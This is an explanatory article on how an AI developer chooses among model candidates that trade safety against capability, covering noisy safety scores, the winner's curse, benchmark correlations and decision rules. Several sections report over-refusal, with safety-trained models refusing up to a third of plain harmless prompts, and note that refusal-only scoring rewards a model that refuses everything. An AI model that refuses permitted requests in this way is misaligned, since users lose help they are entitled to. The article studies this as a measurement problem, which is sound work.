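# Choosing between safer and more capable AI models when one evaluation suite scores them all

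## What is being chosen, and on what evidence

Shortly before it releases a language model, an AI developer usually has several versions and must pick one. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, and large ones can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The versions tend to differ in both safety and capability. A safer version complies with fewer harmful requests or misbehaves less when it works unsupervised. A more capable one is better at coding, mathematics or whatever else its users want. The choice is easy if one version is both the safest and the most capable, but often none is. The developer then relies on an *evaluation suite*, a fixed collection of tests and scoring rules, to compare all the versions.

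Each version's scores are estimates of its safety and capability, and they gradually become less reliable as a developer keeps using the same tests to make decisions.

### Where the candidates come from

A *candidate* is a complete version of a system that the developer could release, consisting of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) and safeguards. The weights alone do not determine how the system behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable, the general-access version, has extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. Anthropic expects Fable's classifiers (filters that screen exchanges) to keep blocking some benign uses. It also found that safety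 instructions in its chat site's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. A developer can therefore produce a more restricted candidate without further training. Busany's *Statistical Software Engineering with Tuned Variables* (2026) similarly treats the model, prompt template and settings as one program variant. The developer decides whether that variant may replace the *incumbent*, the version already in use, which stays if no candidate qualifies.

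Training supplies more candidates, because developers routinely test several *snapshots*, copies of the weights saved at different points in training, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives scores for a 32-billion-parameter model after 750 and after 2,300 steps of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good answers. The safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. A test of following precise instructions rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. The later snapshot is safer and mostly more capable, so safety and capability do not always conflict, but a developer who cared mainly about chat would still have had to weigh chat quality against safety. At an earlier stage, the same team trained with several learning rates,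 compared the results on its suite, tried informal "vibe-test" questions on the best of them, and finally merged two sets of weights into one, creating another candidate.

The sharpest conflicts between safety and capability come from post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and in particular from the data that teach it to refuse. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a reasoning model (one that writes out its thinking before it answers), each with five passes over 1,000 safety examples. For one version they used DirectRefusal, a set they built from short, fixed thoughts followed by a refusal, and for the other they used SafeChain, whose examples contain long chains of reasoning. They then tested each version on 1,000 harmful questions and measured its average accuracy on three mathematics and science tests.

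| Version of the model s1.1-32B | Harmful answers | Average reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| After DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 32.5% |

Neither dataset produces a model that is better on both safety and accuracy. Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminates harmful answers but nearly halves accuracy. Huang and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *safety tax*. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to earlier work on an "alignment tax" by Askell and colleagues in 2021. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance does not drop. By that definition, the tax on this model was 7.1 points with SafeChain and 30.9 with DirectRefusal.

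Training a model to refuse harmful requests can weaken its reasoning, probably because the same weights produce both, so an adjustment that makes one more probable disturbs the other. Huang and colleagues conjecture that safety data harm reasoning less when they resemble the model's own output. In their experiments, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only 1 point on a science test after training on SafeChain, which came from a related model, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Another model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points after training on the same data, and its harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%, a difference small enough to be chance.

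Safety training can also cause *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%. But the refusal rate for harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks rose from about 21% to between 74% and 84%, and the rate for plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to about a third. The model would still score very well on a test that measured only safety, because such a test doesn't count refusals of harmless prompts.

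Developers can adjust the strength of safety training by changing the mixture of data. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) combined 4,000 safety examples with between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones, and found that more general data preserved more ability but improved safety less. Over-refusal nearly doubled in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, when its developers added refusal examples and let the share of general data fall from 49% to 10.6%. In *DataRx* (2026), gains in safety generally came with more over-refusal, but a larger share of safety data did not reliably improve safety. A larger share of the BeaverTails safety dataset made the model less safe. A few examples from another dataset, Aegis, sharply cut the success rate of attacks, but adding more sometimes raised it again.

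The tradeoff between safety and capability also varies. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* recommends LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone, to preserve general ability. The experiments in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* also used LoRA, but over-refusal still rose sharply, which suggests that the method protects general ability without preventing over-refusal. A developer therefore cannot predict the tradeoff from the literature and has to build the candidate models and measure them.

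### An invented case

One invented developer will serve as the example from here on. All figures about it are illustrative and describe no real model.

The developer has twelve candidates: three snapshots from each of two training runs with different data mixtures, each with either of two system prompts. It sends every candidate the same 400 harmful requests. Each request is an *item*, or single test case; in other suites, an item might be a task for an agent, a model that acts on a computer by itself. A *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's answers, marks whether each answer complies with the request. A candidate's *violation rate* is the share of the harmful requests it complies with. The developer has set a *safety limit* of 4%, or 16 violations in 400 requests, as the highest violation rate at which a candidate is eligible for release. Separate tests measure capability.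 The developer wants to release the most capable candidate within the limit, and if there is none, it keeps the incumbent.

### What a score is

Suppose a candidate complies with 14 of the 400 prompts. Its *measured rate*, the share of failures on the items used, is 3.5%. The developer cares much more about the *true rate*, the share of failures to expect on all the cases the items are meant to represent, which it never observes.

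Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how the two relate. He treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Another draw would have given another score, and the *standard error* is the typical size of the gap between the score and the truth that such luck produces. For items that a model either passes or fails, with true rate p and n independent items, it is

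√( p(1 − p) / n ).

With a true rate of 5% and 400 prompts, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 0.0109, or about 1.1 percentage points. In practice the true rate is unknown, so the measured rate is used in its place. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so this candidate will usually score between 2.9% and 7.1%. That range includes the limit. The candidate's true rate is over the limit, but about one time in five it will commit 16 or fewer violations and pass. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

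Scores from small tests are much noisier. The *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* project varied the share of general data in six steps and scored each resulting model for safety on 16 items. The safety score was 100% up to a share of 30%, then 93.8%, 87.5% and 93.8%. Each change in the score came from a single answer, and the standard error at 93.8% is about 6 points, so the project's report rightly calls the apparent dip and recovery inconclusive.

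The formula can also understate the standard error, because it assumes independent items and tests often contain groups of related prompts. If the invented developer's 400 prompts were 100 requests in four wordings each, and a candidate always treated the four alike, the test would have only 100 independent observations and the standard error would be 2.2 points. Miller gives a correction for such clusters; on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, it tripled the standard error. A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, because it picks its words partly at random. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise, but not the noise that comes from which questions happen to be on the test.

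Published comparisons often don't show whether a difference in scores could be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks (standard public tests), of which 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction.

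Scores also depend partly on luck in the training run. *Zuse* (2026), which presents a model for European languages, reports that two small-model results moved by up to 0.5 points when training was repeated on identical data. This variation is a reason to doubt any claim that one training recipe beats another. It matters less when a developer is choosing among finished candidates, because the developer will release those particular weights, whether or not a lucky run produced them.

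### Four uses of the same items

A score is *unbiased* if its average over many possible draws of items would equal the true rate. An unbiased score may still be off by a point or two, but not systematically in the model's favor. Whether a score stays unbiased depends on what the developer has already done with the items.

| Use of the items | What the developer does | Is the score unbiased? |
|---|---|---|
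| Training | Adjusts the weights on the items or on close copies of them | No |
| Guiding development | Reads the scores, then changes data, prompts or safeguards | Not for anything built afterwards |
| Choosing | Scores finished candidates and picks one by the results | For each candidate taken singly, yes; for the one picked, no |
| Confirming | Scores one frozen candidate on items that played no earlier part | Yes |

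Choosing a candidate for its low measured rate biases that rate as an estimate, though people mistake choosing for harmless more easily than any other use. If the 400 prompts had no influence on how the developer built its twelve candidates, all twelve measured rates are unbiased before it chooses. But a low rate is partly good luck, so if the developer picks a candidate for its low rate and then quotes that rate, the figure will tend to understate the true one. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. Guiding development adds to the problem through *adaptive reuse*, which means scoring new candidates on the same items after earlier scores on those items have influenced development.

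The remedy is to divide the items into a *selection set*, which the developer uses to choose among the candidates, and a *confirmation set*, which it leaves unused until it has chosen. Each confirmation set can check only one choice, because if the chosen candidate fails and the developer tries the runner-up on the same items, it is now using those items to select a model.

Some developers publish how they used each test. *Zuse* lists a suite of 20,044 rows that the team used to select models, diagnose errors and plan later runs, and names other collections that the team scored only after freezing the model. One of those later collections shares sources with the main suite, so the separation is imperfect. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a Tamil language model, describes a rule that the team set in advance for choosing a snapshot. No snapshot satisfied the rule, so the team waived one test item,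 froze its finalist, and only then generated replies to a sealed set of prompts. The report says that its development results "are not independent tests".

The evidence on how much this bias matters in practice is somewhat reassuring for capability but thinner for safety. The developers of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, did not run their held-out tests before release, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that gains on the development tests largely carried over to the held-out ones. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) split their suite into development tests and unseen tests, and did not look at the unseen scores while they built their models. The unseen tests cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following, but not safety.

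### Leaks, luck and the wrong test

Suppose one of the twelve candidates has a measured violation rate of 3% but complies with a much larger share of harmful requests once in use. People tend to say that it "overfitted the benchmark", which conflates three different faults.

The candidate may have learned to refuse these particular prompts because they leaked into its training data. The Olmo 3 team searched one stage of its training data for copies of test items and found whole test sets, then compared a training run on the cleaned data with one on the original. The leaks had inflated scores on DROP and several other tests. GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, had leaked completely, yet the cleaned run scored higher on it, apparently because the leaked copies had a different format from the test. A leak is therefore reason to suspect that a score is inflated, but it doesn't prove it.

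Even without a leak, selection can favour models that scored well by chance. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025) describes how a team in a 2025 data-science competition collected snapshots from many training trials and searched for the combination that scored best on its own validation data. The team saw huge improvements locally, but the organisers' online evaluation did not confirm them. The team noticed that it overfitted less when it selected less, and it dropped the elaborate combinations from its final entry.

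The test may also measure the wrong thing. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares grading the same models by whether their answers are harmful with grading them by whether they comply or refuse. Compliance was generally more common than harm, because a model can respond to a bad request with something harmless. A judge that counts every non-refusal as a violation will therefore rate the model that refuses most as the safest, however many prompts are used.

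These problems need different fixes. Using more prompts reduces chance error but doesn't fix leaks. New prompts, written after training ends and not used in the selection, address leaks and the possibility that the chosen candidate scored well partly by luck. They don't help if the judge is counting the wrong thing. In that case, the developer has to go back to what the 4% limit was supposed to prevent.

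## Deciding what to measure and how much safety to trade for capability

A developer with twelve candidates and one evaluation suite has to decide which behaviour counts as safe, and how much capability it would give up for a given gain in safety. The first decision affects the second because two reasonable safety tests can rank the same candidates differently. Improving safety may therefore appear to require giving up a lot of capability under one test and none under another.

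### Harmful requests and their harmless counterparts

The simplest safety score is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. A program that answered every message with "I can't help with that" would get a perfect score but be useless. Some real candidates have a milder form of this problem, such as the 8-billion-parameter model that became prone to over-refusal after its jailbreak training.

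The suite therefore also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Almost any model will give out a cake recipe, but models are more likely to wrongly refuse a question such as how to kill a frozen computer process. XSTest, a public test, includes 250 safe prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The hypothetical developer similarly writes a harmless counterpart for each of its 400 harmful requests, and it sets a limit on over-refusal alongside its 4% limit on violations.

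Agents need the same balance, but counting refusals is often the wrong way to measure their safety. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) uses ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a building is on fire and the user asks the agent to send the most suitable fire crew, so declining is arguably the least safe option. ToolEmu scores safety and helpfulness separately, but Plaut found that under its grading instructions, helpfulness in effect meant completing the task *safely*, so a developer comparing the two scores would have counted safety twice. After he deleted the references to safety from those instructions, the two scores had almost no correlation in his training data (R² = 0.01, meaning that one score accounted for about 1% of the variation in the other).

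Even a test that contains harmless cases can reward blanket caution if its scoring formula is poor. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found an example in R-Judge, which asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its headline score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has precision π and recall 1, which gives

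F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this policy scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe ones, gives the policy 0.5, the same as random guessing. A developer can check its own suite for this fault with very little effort by scoring two dummy candidates, one that always refuses and one that always complies.

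### Whether safety is a single quantity

Most suites contain several safety tests, and it is tempting to average them. That makes sense only if they measure roughly the same thing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, examined the question with a method that exam designers use to separate the ability of a test-taker from the difficulty of the questions. The test-takers here are language models, and a correct answer is a safe response. The probability that a model responds safely to an item is

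1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability on that benchmark, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates models of higher and lower ability. "Ability" means only a tendency to respond in the way the benchmark rewards.

The team tested 192 chat models on eight public benchmarks, with 5,255 items in all, and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. It then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models that had a valid grade on every item the team kept. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among the eight abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted the data poorly. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

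Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the first factor refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlate at 0.89, so including both in a suite adds little. OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful, correlates negatively with both (−0.67 to −0.77). Models that refuse more of the harmful requests usually also refuse more of the harmless ones. The second factor, truthfulness, has almost no correlation with strictness (0.01), and the third, which the team labels contextual harm, has a moderate one (0.65).

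Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard is a straightforward test of over-refusal. A developer who averaged all eight scores could therefore raise a model's average by making it refuse more requests of every kind. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting abilities separately where the data show they are distinct, and justifying the weights in any combined score.

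The factors are less certain than the correlations. One standard method of counting the factors gave three and another gave two, and the team treats its labels as summaries of a pattern rather than established properties. The models also come from many companies with different refusal policies, so a strong negative correlation across them may not hold among candidates that one developer trained from the same base model. The correlation is still a good reason to test for both kinds of error.

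The same work suggests a way to track snapshots during training with fewer test items. About ten items, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to rank models on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard in nearly the same order as the full benchmarks (correlations of 0.92 to 0.94). Such a short test could not settle whether a candidate meets a 4% limit. A fixed 25-item test of refusal strictness had a typical error of 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is larger than the 0.04 limit.

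### Safety tests that track capability

Some safety tests largely measure capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *Safetywashing*, a term for passing off general gains in capability as progress in safety. They took the scores of 24 base models (raw text predictors) and 22 chat models on 14 capability benchmarks. They used the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks that best accounts for the differences between models, as each model's capability score. It explained 71% of the variance among the chat models. They then computed the rank correlation between that score and each safety test, with every test arranged so that higher means safer.

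| Safety test | What it tests | Correlation with capability, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | +0.83 |
| ETHICS | Moral judgement | +0.80 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking in text games | +0.46 |
| HarmBench, direct requests | Refusing harmful requests | −0.37 to +0.24, by category |
| Sycophancy | Not flattering or giving in to the user | −0.73 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.86 to −0.87 |

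If a developer used ETHICS and TruthfulQA as its safety score, its most capable candidates would probably also look the safest, and there would seem to be no trade-off. Using WMDP instead would show a steep trade-off among the same candidates, because the knowledge that lowers a model's WMDP safety score also helps on ordinary science tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) defends that kind of scoring. It treats safety benchmarks as measures of potential harm, so GPT-5 may rate worse than GPT-2 simply because GPT-2 could not have designed a weapon.

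There are good objections to reading much into these correlations. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two scores could rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. If developers removed weapons knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP would weaken or reverse without any change to the test. The choice of models can also raise or lower a correlation. Ren and colleagues accept that their results depend on the models and benchmarks they used, and partly for this reason they analysed base and chat models separately. On HarmBench's direct requests, base models became less safe as they became more capable (correlations of −0.41 to −0.54), while most of the correlations for chat models were close to zero. They also warn that a low correlation can mean that a test is bad.

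More fundamentally, they asked where researchers should direct their effort, and answered that it should go to safety problems that greater capability will not solve by itself. A developer about to release a model has a different question, because users benefit from a truthful model whether or not its truthfulness is a by-product of capability. Tests like TruthfulQA can stay in a release suite, but a good score on them is weak evidence of any safety beyond what the capability score already implies.

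Wang and colleagues later found that the link to capability can depend on the scoring formula as much as on the test. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy on R-Judge had a rank correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless, had a correlation of 0.16. Specificity's correlation had been 0.85 across the first nine models.

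R-Judge and two benchmarks that test the model as an agent ranked 18 models in quite different orders. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but it had the lowest specificity on R-Judge, recognising only 4% of harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm's score does not distinguish refusing a task from failing at it, so a model can look safe because it is too weak to complete the task.

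### How large the trade-off is

Comparisons of only a few models often suggest a trade-off that doesn't exist. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between safety on AgentHarm and specificity on R-Judge, which suggested that models that refuse harmful tasks also tend to flag safe cases as unsafe. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A developer with twelve candidates from two training runs should be at least as cautious about any pattern among them.

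*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts 40 behavioural benchmarks, 24 of which score only safety and so cannot measure a trade-off with capability. It also notes preliminary reports, from several separate benchmarks, that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

Better evidence comes from experiments that change the training of one model and measure both safety and capability. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* compares ordinary LoRA with SafeLoRA on four small models trained on tasks with checkable answers. SafeLoRA takes the finished LoRA update and, where it strays too far from the directions in which earlier safety training moved the weights, projects it back towards them. For each model and task, the comparison uses the most accurate LoRA version, the most accurate SafeLoRA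 version and the safest SafeLoRA version. The table gives some of the results, with accuracy first and the share of harmful answers second.

| Model and task | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, school mathematics | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, science | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 3.3% |
| Qwen-8B, school mathematics | 76.8% / 7.0% | 81.6% / 5.9% | 71.0% / 5.1% |
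| Qwen-8B, science | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% |

For Llama-8B on mathematics, the first gain in safety cuts harmful answers by more than half and lowers accuracy by only 0.7 points. Gaining another 0.7 points of safety lowers accuracy by 18 points. For Qwen-8B on mathematics, the more accurate SafeLoRA version is both safer and more accurate than LoRA, so there is no trade-off between the two. On science, both SafeLoRA versions of Qwen-8B are less safe and less accurate than LoRA. The safest Llama-8B version trades more than 6 points of accuracy on science for about six fewer harmful answers in 1,840 questions.

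The scores in the table are slightly inflated because the team also used them to pick the versions. All the safety questions were harmful. The team took 200 of them from XSTest but left out that test's 250 safe prompts, so some of the apparent gains in safety could be over-refusal. One version of Qwen-4B, trained on a task with one-letter answers, replied to many safety questions with a single letter, and the judge model wrongly marked many of these replies as unsafe. The baseline matters too, since training on mathematics made Llama-8B safer than the original model on the SORRY-Bench questions but less safe on another set. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) had already found surprising variation in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up.

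A trade-off appeared more consistently when researchers tried to improve a model on one narrow task without making it worse elsewhere. In 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods in two settings. In the first, they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to stop the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects. In the second, they taught a small model arithmetic from examples in which the user was always right, which also taught it to agree with users who were wrong. Adding a modest amount of alignment data to the training mix did not prevent the unwanted behaviour, and giving those data enough weight to prevent it made the model worse at the task. The best method was a KL penalty, which penalises the model during training when its answers on the alignment data move away from the original model's, but it only reduced the trade-off. The medical case is artificial,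 since "task performance" there means giving bad advice, and the arithmetic results were noisy.

Plaut's experiments with agents are the most extensive of these. He trained four open models by direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses, for safety, for helpfulness, for one after the other, or for both together. He tested each model on 72 tasks that its training had not used, with a different grader from the one that scored its training data. To see whether safety training lasts, he computed

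(safety after S then H − safety after H alone) / (safety after S alone − safety after H alone),

where S is safety training and H is helpfulness training. The average was 0.84, so 84% of the gain in safety survived later training for helpfulness. The reverse was not true: safety training wiped out nearly all of the earlier gain in helpfulness.

Across all the training configurations, changes in safety and helpfulness lay close to a downward-sloping straight line (R² = 0.77). Training for both at once gave a result on the same line. The tasks don't require this trade-off, because an agent can earn full marks on both scales by gathering information before it acts. One grader gave GPT-5.1, which supplied some of the training examples, 2.60 out of 3 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety. The same grader gave the open models at most 1.80 for safety before Plaut trained them. Plaut notes that he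 had fewer examples for joint training and tried only one training method on one benchmark, so a better training setup might produce results off the line.

His scores for the untrained open models show the opposite pattern. Llama 3.2 3B was both the least helpful and the least safe, and the safest model, a version of Qwen 3 14B, was among the most helpful. Safety and helpfulness can improve together across models from different makers even when versions of any one model trade one for the other. A developer choosing among versions of its own model faces that trade-off, and correlations across the whole market, including those in *Safetywashing*, are a poor guide to it.

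### Five candidates on a frontier

Suppose the invented developer knew the true violation rates of five of its candidates, so luck doesn't affect the scores. All five pass its check for over-refusal. The last three columns each give a combined score with a different weight on safety.

| Candidate | Violation rate | Capability (out of 100) | Score, w = 2 | Score, w = 4 | Score, w = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
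| A | 2% | 60 | 56 | 52 | 46 |
| B | 3% | 64 | 58 | 52 | 43 |
| C | 3.9% | 71 | 63.2 | 55.4 | 43.7 |
| D | 5% | 74 | 64 | 54 | 39 |
| E | 4.5% | 68 | 59 | 50 | 36.5 |

C is both safer and more capable than E, so the developer can drop E however it weighs safety against capability. The other four form the *Pareto frontier*, meaning that for each of them, no other candidate is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Moving from one of these four to another means giving up some safety for more capability, or the reverse, so the developer needs a rule for choosing among them.

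One rule is a *weighted sum*. The developer releases the candidate with the highest value of

U = c − w·v,

where c is capability, v is the violation rate in percentage points, and w is the number of capability points it would give up to avoid one point of violations. C beats D when 71 − 3.9w is greater than 74 − 5w, which happens once w is above about 2.7. A beats C once w is above about 5.8. D therefore wins for low weights, C for middling ones and A for high ones.

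B is not the best choice under any weighting of capability against violations. Going from A to B gains 4 points of capability for one extra point of violations, and going from B to C gains another 7 points for only 0.9. A developer who finds the first exchange worthwhile would therefore prefer C to B. On a graph, B lies below the straight line between A and C. Ignatov (2026), in *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, found that models like B are common on 117 published frontiers comparing models' errors with their use of resources such as computing time. On a typical frontier, 62.5% of the models were not the best choice under any weighting. The same geometry applies to safety, but the percentage may not, because these frontiers do not concern safety and he used logarithmic scales.

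A weighted sum is attractive because it makes the developer state how much capability it would trade for safety and apply that rate consistently. B can never win under a weighted sum, and the developer is right to pass over it if harm is proportional to the violation rate. But if something changes abruptly at 3%, perhaps because a contract or regulator sets a maximum there, the formula omits the most important fact. A weighted sum also lets a large enough gain in capability offset any amount of harm. At w = 4, a candidate with a 10% violation rate would beat C if it scored 96.

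A *safety limit* avoids that. The developer sets a limit L and chooses the candidate with the highest c among those whose v is at most L. A 4% limit selects C and a 3% limit selects B. Outsiders can understand and check such a limit, and the developer can derive it from the harm it is prepared to accept. If users sent 50,000 harmful requests a month, for example, a 4% rate would mean 2,000 harmful answers.

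The weakness of a limit is that only the side a candidate falls on counts. If A and C were the only candidates, the developer would release C under the 4% limit even if C scored only 61, accepting nearly twice A's violations for one more point of capability. The developer would also reject a candidate at 4.1% that was far better than C at everything else. Because the most capable eligible candidate is often just under the limit, this rule tends to select candidates that could have passed through a little luck. A single rate also counts a recipe for a stink bomb the same as one for a nerve agent. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* notes that few benchmarks weight failures by severity. Separate limits for different kinds of harm would help.

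Under *strict priority* for safety, the developer picks the model with the lowest v, here A, and uses c only to break ties. The rule suits harms so grave or irreversible that no gain in capability could make up for them. It is hard to defend for ordinary refusals because exact ties are rare, so capability almost never matters and one answer in 400 may decide the release. Without the check on over-refusal, a model that refused everything would be chosen.

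Treating rates within one point of each other as tied, an obvious fix, can make the developer's preferences circular. B beats A and C beats B on capability, because each pair is tied on safety, but A beats C on safety. The developer can avoid this cycle by measuring the tolerance only from the safest candidate, which selects B but amounts to adopting a safety limit of 3%.

The last of the common rules is *distance to an ideal point*. The developer imagines a perfect candidate with violation rate v* and capability c*, and picks the real one with the smallest

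√( ((v − v*)/s₁)² + ((c* − c)/s₂)² ),

where s₁ and s₂ put the two measures on comparable scales. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, discuss this rule for classifiers that must be both accurate and fair. It has the merit that the nearest candidate is always on the Pareto frontier. It can also select candidates like B that a weighted sum cannot reach.

When a developer picks the model nearest to an ideal point, the scales of the two measures implicitly set the weight between them. If the ideal is 0% violations and a capability of 100, D is nearest when both measures are in percentage points, but A is nearest when violations are counted per thousand. Dividing each measure by its range among the candidates removes this dependence on units, but the result then depends on which candidates are included. With the best observed values, 2% and 74, as the ideal, C is nearest. Adding a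 sixth candidate with 12% violations and a capability of 75 stretches the scales enough to make D nearest, even though nobody would release the sixth candidate. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their version assumes users have no preference between the two criteria. A developer who does have a preference would do better to state it as a weight or a limit.

A developer can also combine rules. For a release decision, the best combination is probably a safety limit, with a weighted sum to choose among the models that meet it. The limit excludes models with high violation rates however capable they are, and the weight gives credit for safety beyond the minimum. With a 4% limit, the developer would release C if w = 4 and A if w = 7. Using the limit alone, the developer would release C in both cases.

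### Fixing the rule before seeing the scores

Each of the four candidates on the frontier is the right choice under some defensible rule. Strict priority gives A, a 3% limit gives B, a 4% limit gives C, and a weighted sum with w = 2 gives D. Someone who has seen the table and wants to release D can sincerely come to believe that 2 was always the sensible weight, and then the rule no longer constrains the decision.

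The choice of rule can also change which model is selected when the scores are real. Han and colleagues applied seven selection rules to four methods for removing bias from a classifier of biographies, and each method came out best under at least one rule. Ignatov applied eight rules that need no fitted model or extra settings to 96 published frontiers with a single cost. On a typical frontier, the rules selected five different models. For one rule in current use, changing only the units changed the selected model on 94 of the 96 frontiers.

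The developer should therefore write down its rule before it scores any candidate. The record should name the tests, define what the judge model should count as a violation, and set the safety limit, the ceiling on over-refusal and any weights. It should also say how to break ties and that the current model stays if no candidate qualifies. Trying several weightings after scoring makes it more likely that a candidate wins with a flattering score by chance. A rule written in advance can still turn out badly, as the team behind the Tamil model found, but the team reported the exception it made, so readers can judge it for themselves.

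## Why the chosen candidate looks better than it is

Writing the rule down in advance stops the developer from adjusting it to suit a favourite, but the scores will still make whichever candidate the rule picks look better than it is. This is called the winner's curse, and a simple case shows how large it can be.

### Twelve equally unsafe candidates

Suppose all twelve candidates have a true violation rate of 5%. Suppose also that each one answers its own 400 prompts, drawn independently of the others', and that the judge model makes no mistakes. The candidates are then equally safe, and every difference between their scores is luck. The standard error e of each score is 1.09 points, and the scores follow a roughly normal distribution, so the measured rate of candidate i is

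5% + e·Zᵢ,

where Z₁, Z₂ and so on are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The lowest of K such scores has an expected value of

5% − e·κ,

where κ is the average size of the largest of K standard normal draws. It is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.63 for twelve and 2.25 for fifty. With twelve candidates, the winner's expected score is therefore 5 − 1.63 × 1.09, or 3.2%.

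The normal curve is only an approximation, because violations come in whole numbers and their distribution is slightly lopsided. If X is one candidate's number of violations, the exact expected lowest count is the sum of P(X > k)¹² over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. That gives 13.2 violations, or 3.3%. The lowest of the twelve scores will match or exceed the true rate of 5% in only about one in 2,000 such comparisons.

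The bias comes from using scores to choose a candidate, and it arises even when the tests are sound and nobody cheats. If the developer picked a candidate at random, its measured violation rate would still average 5%. Picking by capability alone would also leave the violation rate unbiased, provided that luck on the harmful prompts was unrelated to luck on the capability tests. But the capability score would then be inflated, because the candidate with the highest score has usually had some luck on those tests.

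The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from twelve to fifty raises it by about 40%. Like the standard error, it halves when the number of prompts quadruples.

### Candidates that really differ

Real candidates are not all equally safe, and the one with the best score is then usually better than average as well as lucky. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for separating the two. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true rates and e the standard error of each independent score. If both the true rates and the errors are normal, the share of the winner's measured advantage over the average candidate that is real is, on average,

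s² / (s² + e²).

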